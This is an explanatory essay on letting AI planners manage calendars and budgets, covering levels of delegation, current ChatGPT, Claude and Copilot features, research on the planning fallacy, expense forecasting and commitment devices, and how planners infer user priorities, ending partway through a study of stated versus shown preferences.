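# Letting an AI planner allocate your time and money: effects on results, skill and self-knowledge

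## What people hand over to an AI planner

A planner is any outside person or program that proposes how to allocate someone's time or money, or allocates it for them. Secretaries and financial advisers have long done this work, and so have simple programs such as the standing order that moves part of a salary into savings. An AI planner uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes requests in ordinary language and works from records the person lets it see, mostly calendars and bank transactions. During 2026 the big chatbots gained direct connections to their users' bank accounts, and some office calendar assistants began to accept, decline and move meetings under standing instructions.

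Colleen, an invented project manager at a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, planned with a paper diary and a spreadsheet until last spring. Now she asks an assistant every Sunday evening to lay out her week: her meetings, a Tuesday swim, and two evenings for an accounting course she means to finish by June. On the first of each month she asks it for a budget that covers the rent, pays down a credit card, allows for dinner out with her brother most Fridays, and leaves something for a car. Her bills get paid on time, her meetings clash less often than they did, and she has stopped opening the spreadsheet.

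Comparing Colleen's plans with the ones she used to make can show whether the plans are better, but not what happens to her attention, her skill at planning and her sense of what she wants. Those effects may depend on how much she has handed over.

### Five levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much the planner does before Colleen has to do anything herself.

| Level | Her calendar | Her budget |
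|---|---|---|
| Inform | The planner shows that meetings took eleven hours last week. | The planner shows that restaurants took $500 last month. |
| Advise | It recommends Monday and Wednesday for the course, and she enters the evenings herself. | It recommends paying off the card before saving for the car, and she makes the payments. |
| Propose and wait for approval | It drafts the two evenings, which enter the calendar when she clicks. | It prepares a $300 card payment, which leaves the account when she approves. |
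| Act unless stopped | It announces that Thursday's meeting will move to Friday at five o'clock today unless she objects. | It announces a $200 transfer to savings for tomorrow morning unless she cancels. |
| Act and report | It moves the meeting and posts a notice. | It makes the transfer and lists it in a monthly summary. |

Advice and proposals can contain the same plan, but Colleen has to carry out advice herself, while she can accept a proposal with one click. Nothing happens if she overlooks a proposal, but further down the table, the planner announces that it will act unless stopped, and if she overlooks that announcement, it moves the money. Once a planner acts first and reports later, she can only undo what it has done, which is easy for a block of study time but harder for a declined invitation that her boss has already read.

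The same assistant can work at several of these levels at once. Colleen might let it reschedule her swim without asking her, but want to see every payment.

### What the finance assistants can read and do

OpenAI let US subscribers connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT from 15 May 2026 on the Pro plan and from 25 June on the Plus plan, according to its *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). By late 2026 OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, also listed US users on the Free and Go plans. The connection runs through Plaid, which passes bank data to apps with the customer's permission. ChatGPT receives balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. Users can separately link the credit bureau Experian to add a credit report and score, which update monthly. They can also tell ChatGPT things that no bank record holds, such as a loan from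 their parents or the minimum they want to keep in checking. ChatGPT stores these as "financial memories" that users can view and delete.

On the scale above, ChatGPT informs and advises. It cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (an adviser with a legal duty to put the client's interests first) and that users are responsible for their own financial decisions.

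The advice can still be very specific. OpenAI's announcement showed two answers to the same request for help saving a little more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave general tips, such as cancelling two or three subscriptions and waiting 48 hours before larger purchases. With accounts linked, it used spending data from 1 February to 9 May. It capped dining at $450 a month and shopping at $300, set targets of $400 for transport and $125 to $150 a week for groceries, and suggested a small cleanup of subscriptions. It estimated that these changes would save about $705 a month and recommended an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings.

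Anthropic followed on 5 November with a test version of Claude Personal Finance for US subscribers on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, described a read-only connection, also through Plaid. Claude can use balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions to categorize expenses, compare months, flag duplicate charges and list upcoming bills. It cannot transfer funds, manage accounts or invest. It also has access to less data than ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported that it cannot access investment holdings, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, reported that it cannot access retirement accounts or the mortgage rate.

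An AI planner can produce a budget that looks reliable even when it has only half the records. If Colleen asks Claude whether to put a spare $300 toward her credit card or her retirement account, she has to supply the retirement account details herself. ChatGPT may be missing details about the card, since OpenAI warns that some banks share a balance but leave out the interest rate or the due date.

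Some smaller services offer more than advice. The budgeting app Monarch lets users give an AI tool permission either to read their data or to read and change it. According to Monarch's *Connect Your AI Tools to Your Finances*, the wider permission covers creating and editing transactions, tags and rules. With it, the tool could change Colleen's financial records but not move her money, although a mislabelled transaction would still distort her budget. Era, a finance service that Claude users have been able to connect since May 2026, advertises more. In a press release carried by Financial IT, *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026), it promises to turn financial goals into "automated actions that show up as real changes". This is sales language and doesn't specify which actions Era would take without asking first.

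### Calendar assistants act more freely

Large companies' AI assistants now do more with calendars than give advice. In Google's messaging app, Google Chat, the Gemini assistant suggests times and attendees for a meeting, and the user approves and books it with one click (GadgetBond, *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini*, 2026). Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine, can read a user's calendar and create events in it (Pal, *Personal Intelligence in Search now connects to Google Calendar*, 2026). In Microsoft's Outlook, the Copilot assistant can set up recurring blocks of focus time (Horsey, *New Outlook Features That Will Change How You Manage Your Inbox*, 2026).

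Copilot can also act alone. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* explains how to write standing rules in plain language, such as accepting every meeting from a manager if the user is free, declining whatever conflicts with an existing meeting, or deleting cancelled events. Microsoft released the feature to early-access users in late April and early May 2026. It combines two levels of delegation: the user reviews and approves each rule once, and Copilot can then apply it to individual invitations for months without asking again.

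A related Copilot feature moves events that are already in the user's Outlook calendar. In one version of its instructions, Microsoft limited the feature to personal appointments and one-to-one meetings, on days and at times the user has marked as acceptable. Copilot moves such an event only when the user accepts or schedules something else for the same time, and it reports the change in Outlook's notifications pane. The new event has to count as "busy" or "out of office". If it is marked "tentative", Microsoft notes, Copilot does not move the existing event. A user who does not know this could easily assume there was no conflict.

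People can have formal control over an AI planner and still find it hard to use. Koskela (2026), in *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, describes clicking a pop-up that offered automatic replies "without a second thought", after which Copilot accepted a manager's invitations before Koskela could intervene. Microsoft's instructions describe a settings page and a way to review Copilot's actions, but Koskela found the settings page practically empty. Koskela could change the rules only by asking Copilot about "email triage"; asking about "rules" or "instructions" didn't work. This is one user's blog post, and the fault may have been local or short-lived, but it shows that someone can agree to delegate in a second and then take much longer to undo it.

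Calendar assistants also make plain mistakes. In *ScheduleMe*, Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues (2025) built a prototype assistant that books, edits and deletes events on request, and had 20 people carry out five to seven operations each. The participants reported success on 92 percent of tasks and 0.12 errors per task, and rated their trust in the assistant at 4.3 out of 5. In a separate test with 20 commands in each of six languages, the assistant got all 20 right in English but only 14 in Sinhala, where it failed on most of the edits and deletions. The prototype ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, so current products probably do better. Still, a planner needs to edit and delete events to rearrange a week by itself.

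People have probably handed over their calendars more than their bank accounts because a misplaced payment can bounce the rent, which is usually worse than the annoyance of a misplaced meeting. Banks are wary too, and Keverenge noted that Bank of America has warned its customers against giving AI assistants their passwords.

### How many people ask AI about money

OpenAI said in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month asked ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial goals. In August, Experian reported that 62 percent of regular ChatGPT users turn to AI for money goals (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT users in the UK gain their 1250 Experian credit score*). Both companies have a commercial interest in people using ChatGPT for their finances, since Experian supplies the credit scores that ChatGPT displays.

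The two figures show that asking a chatbot about money is common, but neither measures how many people let one run their budget, which is probably a much smaller number. OpenAI published its count on the day the account connections first opened, so almost everyone in it was asking without linked accounts. A person who once asked what an index fund is may also count as much as someone who follows a monthly budget.

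### Three kinds of self-knowledge

"Knowing yourself" covers several abilities, and a planner can affect each of them differently.

Predictive self-knowledge is knowing what you will do, spend or finish. Colleen has it if she expects to spend $500 on restaurants next month and then does. Evaluative self-knowledge is knowing what you want and how much it matters to you. For Colleen, this includes knowing whether Fridays with her brother are worth waiting longer for the car. Knowledge of one's ability here means knowing how well you can plan without help.

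Suppose the planner shows Colleen two years of her own spending. Her forecasts should improve, because she no longer has to rely on the months she happens to remember. Suppose it also sets her a restaurant cap, which seems reasonable, so she keeps to it. She now predicts her spending better than before, but she has not had to ask what her Fridays out are worth to her. When she used the spreadsheet she had to ask, if only because she could not balance the budget without cutting something.

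Colleen can also misjudge her own ability during the same months. After six budgets in a row come out right, she concludes that she has become good with money. She may have, or the planner may be doing all the work. She can't tell which from those months, because she planned none of the six budgets alone.

The opposite can also happen. If a planner shows Colleen the price of the car and of the Fridays and has her choose between them, she might learn more about her priorities than she did from the spreadsheet. But she may stop predicting next month's spending herself, because a forecast is always on the screen.

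### Agency, offloading and errors

Agency is a person's capacity to make their own decisions and act on them. Delegation does not automatically reduce it. Colleen exercises agency when she decides to have an AI planner handle her bills, much as she does when she hires an accountant. It is harder to say whether she keeps her agency when she no longer knows what she has delegated, or could no longer take it back.

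Offloading means using an outside aid in place of one's own memory or reasoning. Colleen already offloaded some of her memory to a paper diary, and the planner also takes over some of the weighing of options. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never gaining it, because a tool does the work instead. Offloading can lead to deskilling, but a person may also hand over a task every week and still be able to do it.

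Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when available evidence shows that it is wrong. The savings plan that OpenAI published can illustrate both. Suppose Colleen's accounts showed the same totals. The plan lists about $1,620 of dining over 98 days, or roughly $500 a month. A $450 cap would save her about $50 a month, but the plan lists a saving of $200. She spent about $390 a month on shopping, so the $300 cap would save around $90, but the plan again lists $200. Compared with her average spending, all the targets together would save $240 to $350 a month, at most half of the plan's $705 total.

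Colleen is complacent if she sets up the $500 transfer without doing this sum, which takes a few minutes and uses only figures in the plan. If she does the sum, sees the gap and sets up the transfer anyway because the planner recommended it, she is showing automation bias. In both cases, her checking account falls short by at least $150 every month unless she has spare money elsewhere in her budget.

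## Why people's own plans for time and money go wrong

People who plan for themselves usually underestimate how long tasks will take and how much they will spend, and they often abandon even realistic plans. An AI planner only has to improve on these flawed plans to be useful. How much it can help depends on how large the errors are and how many of them people could correct in a few minutes on their own.

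### Tasks take longer than people expect

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most projects like it have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada when they would hand in their honours theses. Four students had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 met their own date. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that date.

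Even so, students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did (the correlation was 0.77). They knew a good deal about their own theses, and their main mistake was not allowing for a delay that nearly all of them had. Students also underestimated small chores, such as cleaning the apartment or fixing a bicycle, which they expected to finish in 5.0 days but finished in 9.2. They were about 70 percent sure they would meet their predicted dates, but met only 42.5 percent of them.

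People are much better at estimating how long work will take than when they will finish it. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) followed 125 adults who completed a project of their own choosing, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reviews. They expected to spend 17.4 hours on it and spent 17.3, but they finished about a day closer to the deadline than they had predicted. Colleen may know that an accounting assignment takes six hours, but she is more likely to misjudge when she will find those hours, given everything else in her week.

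Colleen could correct for this if she used her own history, but people rarely do. Buehler and colleagues had 78 students speak their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71 percent of the thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 percent about what might delay it, and 7 percent about past projects. When the researchers asked, most of the students could remember being late. They blamed temporary, one-off causes more often for their own lateness than for a friend's. If Colleen blames last year's unfinished course on a burst pipe that has since been fixed, she has no reason to allow extra time this year. Some of the students' excuses may have been true, since they chose which late project to describe and may have chosen an unusual one.

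People do not underestimate how long others will take in the same way. In a further experiment, observers read about students who had an hour-long computer assignment to complete within one or two weeks. The students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days, the observers predicted 8.5, and the students took 6.8. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students. An outsider will therefore probably be less optimistic than Colleen about her accounting course, but not necessarily more accurate. The observers' predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

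### A typical month costs less than an average one

When people predict their spending, they do consult the past, but they remember the wrong part of it. For *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*, Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022) asked 187 members of a Canadian credit union to predict their spending for the next month. They predicted about $2,277 and spent about $2,694, so their predictions were 15.5 percent too low.

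According to the researchers, people forecast their spending from purchases that come easily to mind, such as groceries and petrol, at their usual prices. When 55 students thought aloud about the coming week's spending, 84 percent mentioned typical expenses and only half added anything for the unexpected. Such a forecast is close to the mode, the most common value, which for most people's spending is below the mean because one car repair can double a week's total, while spending cannot fall below zero.

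Suppose a household spends £2,000 in nine months of the year and £3,200 in the three months that contain the car insurance, the summer holiday and Christmas. The year costs 9 × £2,000 + 3 × £3,200 = £27,600, so the mean is £2,300 a month, while the mode is £2,000. If the household budgets £2,000 a month, it will be exactly right in nine months and still end the year £3,600 short. The error is hard to notice because the budget is right so often that each expensive month looks like an exception.

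Howard and colleagues tested whether the distribution of past spending affects predictions by itself. They showed 400 people one of two versions of a year of invented weekly expenses, one figure at a time. Both versions averaged $200, but in one the most common figure was $190. People who saw that version predicted $191 for the next week, and the others predicted $198. The distribution cannot be the whole explanation, though. Users of a British budgeting app underestimated their grocery spending by 22 percent, even though their grocery bills are much less lopsided than their online shopping.

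### Forecasting from past cases

Both errors have the same remedy, reference class forecasting. The person making the plan picks a group of similar past cases, lists how each turned out, and starts from that list instead of from a story about how this case should go.

The household in the example would look at its last twelve months, budget £2,300 a month, and put aside £300 in each of the nine cheap months. That comes to £2,700, exactly enough to cover the extra £900 in each of the three expensive months, provided the cheap months come first.

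Colleen can do the same with time. Say she expects to finish her accounting course in ten weeks, and her last five projects of that size ran over her estimates by zero, one, two, three and nine weeks. The median overrun was two weeks, so twelve weeks is a sensible forecast. If she wants to promise her boss a date she would have met four times out of five, she should say thirteen weeks.

These corrections remove the bias, the tendency to miss in one direction, but they do not necessarily make a single forecast more accurate. The household that expects £2,300 misses by £300 in nine months and by £900 in the other three, an average of £450. The household that expects £2,000 misses by only £300 on average. To get both the year and the individual months right, a household has to know which months will be expensive. Bank records contain many of those dates, such as the insurance renewal, but nobody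 can look up when the boiler will break.

Buehler and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to correct students' forecasts for the computer assignment. One group only predicted when they would finish and were 1.3 days too optimistic on average. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, but were still a full day too optimistic. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and described how that could happen. Their bias almost disappeared, and 60 percent finished on time, compared with 29 percent of the first group. But their predictions still missed by an average of 1.9 days, no better than the first group's 1.8, because they now overestimated about as often as they underestimated.

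Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much either. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) found in two studies that people who believed they usually finished late were no less optimistic in predicting when they would finish their current project. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants in all, people recalled how much later than predicted similar projects had finished, and used that to forecast the new one. This reduced the bias in three of the four studies.

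The method also depends on finding similar cases. Buehler's students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline. If they had assumed the same for the computer assignment, they would have been far too pessimistic, since they finished it several days early. Colleen would also lack a similar case if she had never taken a course while working full time.

### Correcting the errors without a planner

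A much easier method works surprisingly well for spending. In the last week of the credit union study, half of the members typed three reasons why the coming week's expenses might differ from a typical week's. They overestimated their spending by about $7, while the other half underestimated theirs by about $80. Howard and colleagues repeated the test with 1,738 users of the budgeting app and asked for only one reason. Users underestimated their online shopping by 32 percent without the prompt and overestimated it by 2 percent with it. For groceries, the error shrank only from 22 to 16 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The prompt helps most in categories where unusual purchases are mostly large.

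The credit union members had also logged into their bank accounts every week and reported what they had just spent, right before predicting the next week's spending. They kept underestimating until they got the prompt. So a planner that only shows Colleen what she spent at restaurants last month, the lowest level of delegation, may do little to improve her forecasts. She or the planner also has to relate that spending to the week ahead.

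People can plan their time backward, starting from the finished project and working back to the present one step at a time. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, this led people to predict later finishing times than planning forward or in any order they liked. Only the last experiment recorded when people actually finished. Backward planners finished 0.18 days later than they predicted, compared with 1.93 days for forward planners and 1.21 days for people who had no instructions about direction.

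Better forecasting may not have produced all of that improvement. Among people who completed their projects, backward planners had predicted finishing 2.82 days before the deadline, and people given no instructions had predicted 3.00. The backward planners actually finished 2.64 days before it, and the others 1.79. So most of the difference in accuracy came from when the two groups finished, and with about 40 people in each, that difference in timing may have been luck.

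Other prompts have worked less consistently. Wiese and colleagues describe mixed results for splitting a task into parts and for imagining obstacles, and note that a very detailed plan can make people more optimistic. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students forecast better after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam.

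Colleen could therefore remove much of the bias in her budget by asking herself one question, without giving anyone access to her bank account. But she would have to ask it every month, and the experiments tested it on only one forecast. An AI planner would keep asking it. A realistic forecast doesn't make the work go faster, whoever makes it. Buehler's three groups predicted different dates but finished at about the same time.

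### Plans that people make and then break

People may fail to carry out their best plan even when they can work out what it is. Colleen can forecast her week correctly, decide to study on Wednesday, and then watch television instead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) treats this as a separate problem from limited reasoning in its account of the work that won the economist Richard Thaler the 2017 Nobel prize.

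In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote that people sometimes behave as if they had two competing selves, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. As a boy, Schelling saw a film about an Antarctic expedition and decided to toughen up by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision at bedtime, when he was warm. When he woke up cold in the night, he regretted it and resolved to put the blanket back the next day, but at each bedtime he was warm again and made the same choice.

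In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) built an economic model of this kind of conflict, which they published in a journal in 1981. They divided a person into a "doer", who cares only about the present, and a "planner", who cares about the whole of life and tries to restrain the doer. This planner is part of Colleen herself rather than a program on her phone. Shefrin (2025) calls the model the first formal one in economics to split one decision-maker into two systems.

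People can change their minds about a plan without learning anything new. Suppose Colleen gives anything that happens later only 70 percent of the weight she gives to the present. An evening of study takes 8 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit in June. On Sunday both are in the future, so the effort counts as 5.6 and the benefit as 7, and she plans to study on Wednesday. On Wednesday the effort is immediate and counts as the full 8, while the benefit still counts as 7, so she watches television instead. The next Sunday both are in the future again, and she makes the same plan.

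O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compared people who foresee their future lapses with people who don't, in a model where each person has to do something exactly once. Foresight reduces procrastination when the effort comes before the reward, as with studying, because people know they can't count on themselves to do it later. But it can do harm when the reward comes first. If Colleen is saving for a holiday in August and expects to fritter the money away by May, she may decide to spend it in March. A planner that keeps reminding her how often she breaks her budgets could conceivably make her give up sooner.

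### Tying your own hands

People who expect to stray from a plan can also make straying harder with a commitment device, which is a restriction they place on their own later choices. Schelling mentions alarm clocks placed across the room, and Christmas savings accounts that lock up deposits until November and sometimes pay less interest than ordinary accounts. Savers accept the lower rate because the account keeps them from spending the money early.

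Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test a savings account in which clients agreed not to withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid 4 percent interest, the same as a normal one, and allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random.

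Of the 710 clients, 202 opened the account, and 167 of those also paid a small fee for a locked box to which only the bank had the key. After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. The gain was only 411 pesos, or about $8 a person, because most of them had started with very little. Ashraf and colleagues accept that part of the effect may have come from giving the money a named purpose and not from the limit on withdrawals. They had also offered automatic transfers into the account, but only two of the 202 clients wanted them, partly because many rarely used the accounts that the transfers would have come from.

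Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi reported larger changes from a gentler method. In their Save More Tomorrow plan, American employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their retirement savings, and they could change their minds at any time. According to Ashraf and colleagues, those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their income to 13.6 percent over 40 months. Employees give up nothing when they join and never lose pay they are used to, so the doer has little to object to. The plan's own effect is harder to measure, because employees chose whether to join, and those who did may have been readier to save anyway. The Philippine researchers picked their groups at random to avoid this problem.

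People can also misjudge which restriction they need. In a later Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails*, clients committed to regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. Bank savings rose considerably on average. But a client who sets the penalty too low may miss the instalments anyway and lose the penalty too, so the people who most need a commitment device may also misjudge how strong it has to be.

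### Who is choosing when people limit themselves?

Using a commitment device can be seen as exercising agency. The clients in the Philippines decided what to save for, and nearly half chose a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday. They gave up access to their money for a while to get something they wanted more. In a more extreme case from Schelling, you must endure severe pain for thirty minutes. After five minutes you can stop it by pressing a button, but then it starts again the next day, and every day after that until you last the full thirty minutes. Schelling hoped he would have the strength to disconnect the button. It would be odd to say that someone who did so had lost control of their life.

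The blanket example suggests the opposite reading, that one self is overruling another, since the warm boy enjoyed making a resolution that the cold boy suffered for. The self that makes the rules is not always the wiser one, either. Schelling describes people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally give up and have a good meal in good company, and someone who loses control and gives an overcoat to a shivering stranger. It is not obvious that a friend should help such people stick to the diet or keep the coat.

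The disagreement is about whether the earlier self has any right to bind the later one. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, applies Schelling's idea to AI agents and argues that the right comes from having made the rule explicitly, after reflection and at a distance from temptation. That would explain why a budget Colleen sets on Sunday morning should count for more than one she approves at midnight to clear her notifications. But the warm boy was at a distance from temptation too, and this was a problem because it meant he wasn't feeling the cold.

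Distance alone doesn't make a limit Colleen's own decision. It looks more like hers if she has already lived with something similar, knows what she gives up when it applies, and can revise it later at a calm moment. By that standard, she is making her own decision when she keeps a restaurant cap after trying it for three months. A cap she accepted in January without thinking of her brother is closer to the missing blanket, and when she breaks it on a Friday, she may be judging the evening's worth better than she did in January.

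Some limits guard against other people rather than the person's other self. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin followed up on the Philippine account in *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*. They found that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances if they had been able to open an account. A locked account in a woman's own name may have protected her savings from her husband as much as from herself.

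### Which errors an outside planner can correct

Bias in a forecast is the easiest error for an outside planner to correct. It can average twelve months of spending, including the expensive ones, and has no reason to dismiss last year's late project as an exception. But it can still use the records badly. OpenAI's published savings plan drew on more than three months of transactions and still projected about twice the savings that its own figures supported. Forecasts of time are harder to correct than forecasts of spending, because a calendar shows that Colleen set aside Wednesday evening for her course but not whether she studied. No planner can predict a boiler breakdown, though it can suggest keeping a reserve.

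A planner can also help with failures of will, but usually only if it does more than advise. Colleen already knows that she ought to study and save. If she tells a planner on Sunday to move $200 into savings on payday, it can do so before she is tempted to spend the money, provided it has permission to make transfers, which ChatGPT and Claude do not have. It can't study for her. At most, it can make skipping it harder, for instance by declining a meeting that would take up the evening, or ask for her decision at a better moment. Schelling had heard of a company dining room that took lunch orders at half past nine, when people had just eaten breakfast and found it easy to order sensibly.

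A planner cannot correct a mistaken goal from records alone, because they don't show whether a missed target was a lapse or a sign that the goal was wrong. If Colleen goes over her restaurant cap four Fridays in a row, her bank statement looks the same whether she gave in to temptation or set the cap too low. Someone has to decide which of her preferences the planner should follow, and Colleen herself may not know until she has thought about those Fridays.

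## How a planner turns records and requests into a plan

To divide up Colleen's week, an AI planner needs to estimate how much each activity matters to her. It can use her stated preferences, which are what she says she wants, or her revealed preferences, which are what her past choices suggest. These often disagree. Colleen says her accounting course comes first, but her calendar is full of overtime. Her reflective preferences, which are what she would endorse after thinking about it, might differ from both.

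### From records to a proposal

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised AI agent as working in a loop. The agent builds a profile of the user, keeps a memory of past interactions, makes a plan and acts on it. The user's reaction then changes the profile.

In Colleen's case, the planner collects last year's calendar, her bank transactions and requests such as "keep Fridays free". It infers how much weight she puts on each activity and looks for the best allocation that fits her constraints. These can be hard, such as a shift she can't swap, or soft, such as a preference for studying before nine. The planner then proposes the plan or carries it out, depending on how much she has delegated. If she moves or deletes something, it can revise the weights before the next week.

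The planner can introduce mistakes as soon as it collects the records. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's spending breakdown can be wrong if it counts transfers, credit card payments or reimbursements as spending. If Colleen buys $400 of groceries with her credit card and pays the card bill, a planner that counts both payments will record $800 of spending. She can ask ChatGPT which transactions it included, reclassify any that are wrong and have it remember the correction. If she doesn't notice the error, the planner will infer that she cares more about groceries than she does.

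Planners also rely more on behaviour than on instructions. According to Xu and colleagues, users' stated preferences are often very informative but scarce, so developers fill the gaps with preferences inferred from behaviour. Colleen may give her planner three instructions in a month, while her bank and calendar add a hundred entries.

### Dividing ten free hours

A chatbot doesn't usually solve an equation to plan a week, and its weights may never exist as numbers. A simple formula still shows how much depends on them. Suppose Colleen has H free hours, the planner gives h_i of them to activity i, and w_i is the weight of that activity. The planner then chooses the hours that

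maximise Σ w_i·log(h_i), subject to Σ h_i = H.

The logarithm means that each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. Going from one hour of study to two adds as much as going from three to six. At the margin, more time on activity i adds value at the rate w_i/h_i. If that rate is higher for study than for overtime, Colleen gains by moving some time from overtime to study, and she can keep gaining until the rates are equal. So in the best plan w_i/h_i is the same for every activity, which makes the hours proportional to the weights:

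h_i = H·w_i/Σw.

Suppose Colleen has ten free hours a week and spends six on overtime, one on study and three with friends. If the planner assumes she already divides her time as well as she can, it infers weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The formula then gives each activity the same number of hours as before.

If, on reflection, she would choose weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the same formula would give three hours of overtime, four of study and three with friends. A constraint can also change the plan, even with the original weights. If her course requires at least two hours of study, the planner sets aside those two hours and splits the other eight between overtime and friends in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3.

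| Weights (overtime, study, friends) | Constraint | Overtime | Study | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred: 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | None | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Inferred: 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | At least two hours of study | 5.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Reflective: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | None | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If the reflective weights are the right ones, the old week's value to her falls short of the best week's by 0.35 (in natural logarithms, 0.3·log(6/3) + 0.4·log(1/4) = −0.35). This is the same loss as giving up 29 percent of her free time, or about three hours in every ten. A planner that uses the inferred weights would instead calculate that switching to the week she prefers is like losing 24 percent of her time.

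The inferred weights may be wrong for reasons the calendar doesn't show. Colleen's boss may have required the six hours of overtime. Then she only chose how to split the other four hours, and her overtime shows only that she didn't want more than six hours of it. The weight of overtime could be anywhere from zero to six times the weight of study, but a planner that doesn't know about the requirement would infer six times. Or she may have planned to study and put it off every week, which is the conflict between present and later selves that commitment devices address.

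Updating the weights from her response corrects such errors only if she changes the plan. If she accepts the six-one-three week with one click, the planner gains another week of data that seems to confirm its weights. If she moves an hour from overtime to study, a planner that averages the two weeks will next propose five and a half hours of overtime and one and a half of study, still well short of the four hours of study she would choose on reflection.

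### Learning priorities from calendar conflicts

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, tested whether language models can infer someone's priorities from a year of scheduling decisions. They invented users who worked in research labs and technology companies, and gave each one priorities such as meeting deadlines or looking after junior staff. The models could not see these priorities. To make the users realistic, the researchers interviewed people in those jobs and analysed real calendars. In each round, a model had to accept one of several overlapping events and decline the rest. It could see an organisation chart and how the user had resolved up to 20 earlier conflicts.

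The main test had 104 rounds for each of ten users, with five overlapping events per round, so random guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Think were both wrong about 35 percent of the time, and several smaller models did worse. More importantly for a planner meant to learn about its user, the models hardly improved over the year. GPT-5's error rate was only about 9 percent lower in the last quarter of the rounds than in the first. Showing a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, more of the user's history didn't reliably help either.

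PEARL is the researchers' method for training a model to learn from these decisions. It gives the model a notebook of up to ten short notes, in ordinary language, about the user's priorities. The notebook starts empty, and the model can read and rewrite the notes before each decision. Training rewards the model for giving a valid answer, accepting the right event, using the notebook and ranking the right event near the top. In round t of N, the notebook reward has a weight of 0.5·(1 − t/N), which shrinks over the rounds, and the ranking reward has a weight of 0.5·t/N, which grows. The emphasis therefore shifts from working out the user's priorities to applying them.

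Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. Before training, it was wrong 45 percent of the time, and giving it the notebook only reduced this to 41 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct decisions reduced it to 27 percent and PEARL to 12 percent, so the model had to learn how to use the notebook. With PEARL, the error rate also fell by 76 percent between the first and last quarters of the rounds.

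The method would probably do worse for Colleen than the 12 percent result. The researchers pooled the calendars of four invented organisations and divided them at random into training and test data, so the model may have learned how these particular organisations rank meetings, in addition to how to learn about a new person. The users' priorities also followed fixed rules, and the history always showed the right decision, whereas Colleen might skip a meeting because she is tired or accept a bad proposal without reading it. The untrained models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't tell her mood from a calendar.

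In one of the researchers' examples, a doctor's appointment clashed with a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 put the appointment first, but Qwen3-32B chose the meeting because a medical visit could "generally" move to another day. It treated the appointment as a soft constraint, although nobody can attend on the patient's behalf and the next free slot may be weeks away. Colleen could make this mistake less likely by telling her planner once, in advance, that medical appointments never move.

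### Telling the planner or showing it

Colleen could try to correct the inferred weights by describing what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared descriptions with past choices as ways to tell an AI agent what someone wants. They had 267 American adults each make 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only a participant's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 similar new problems.

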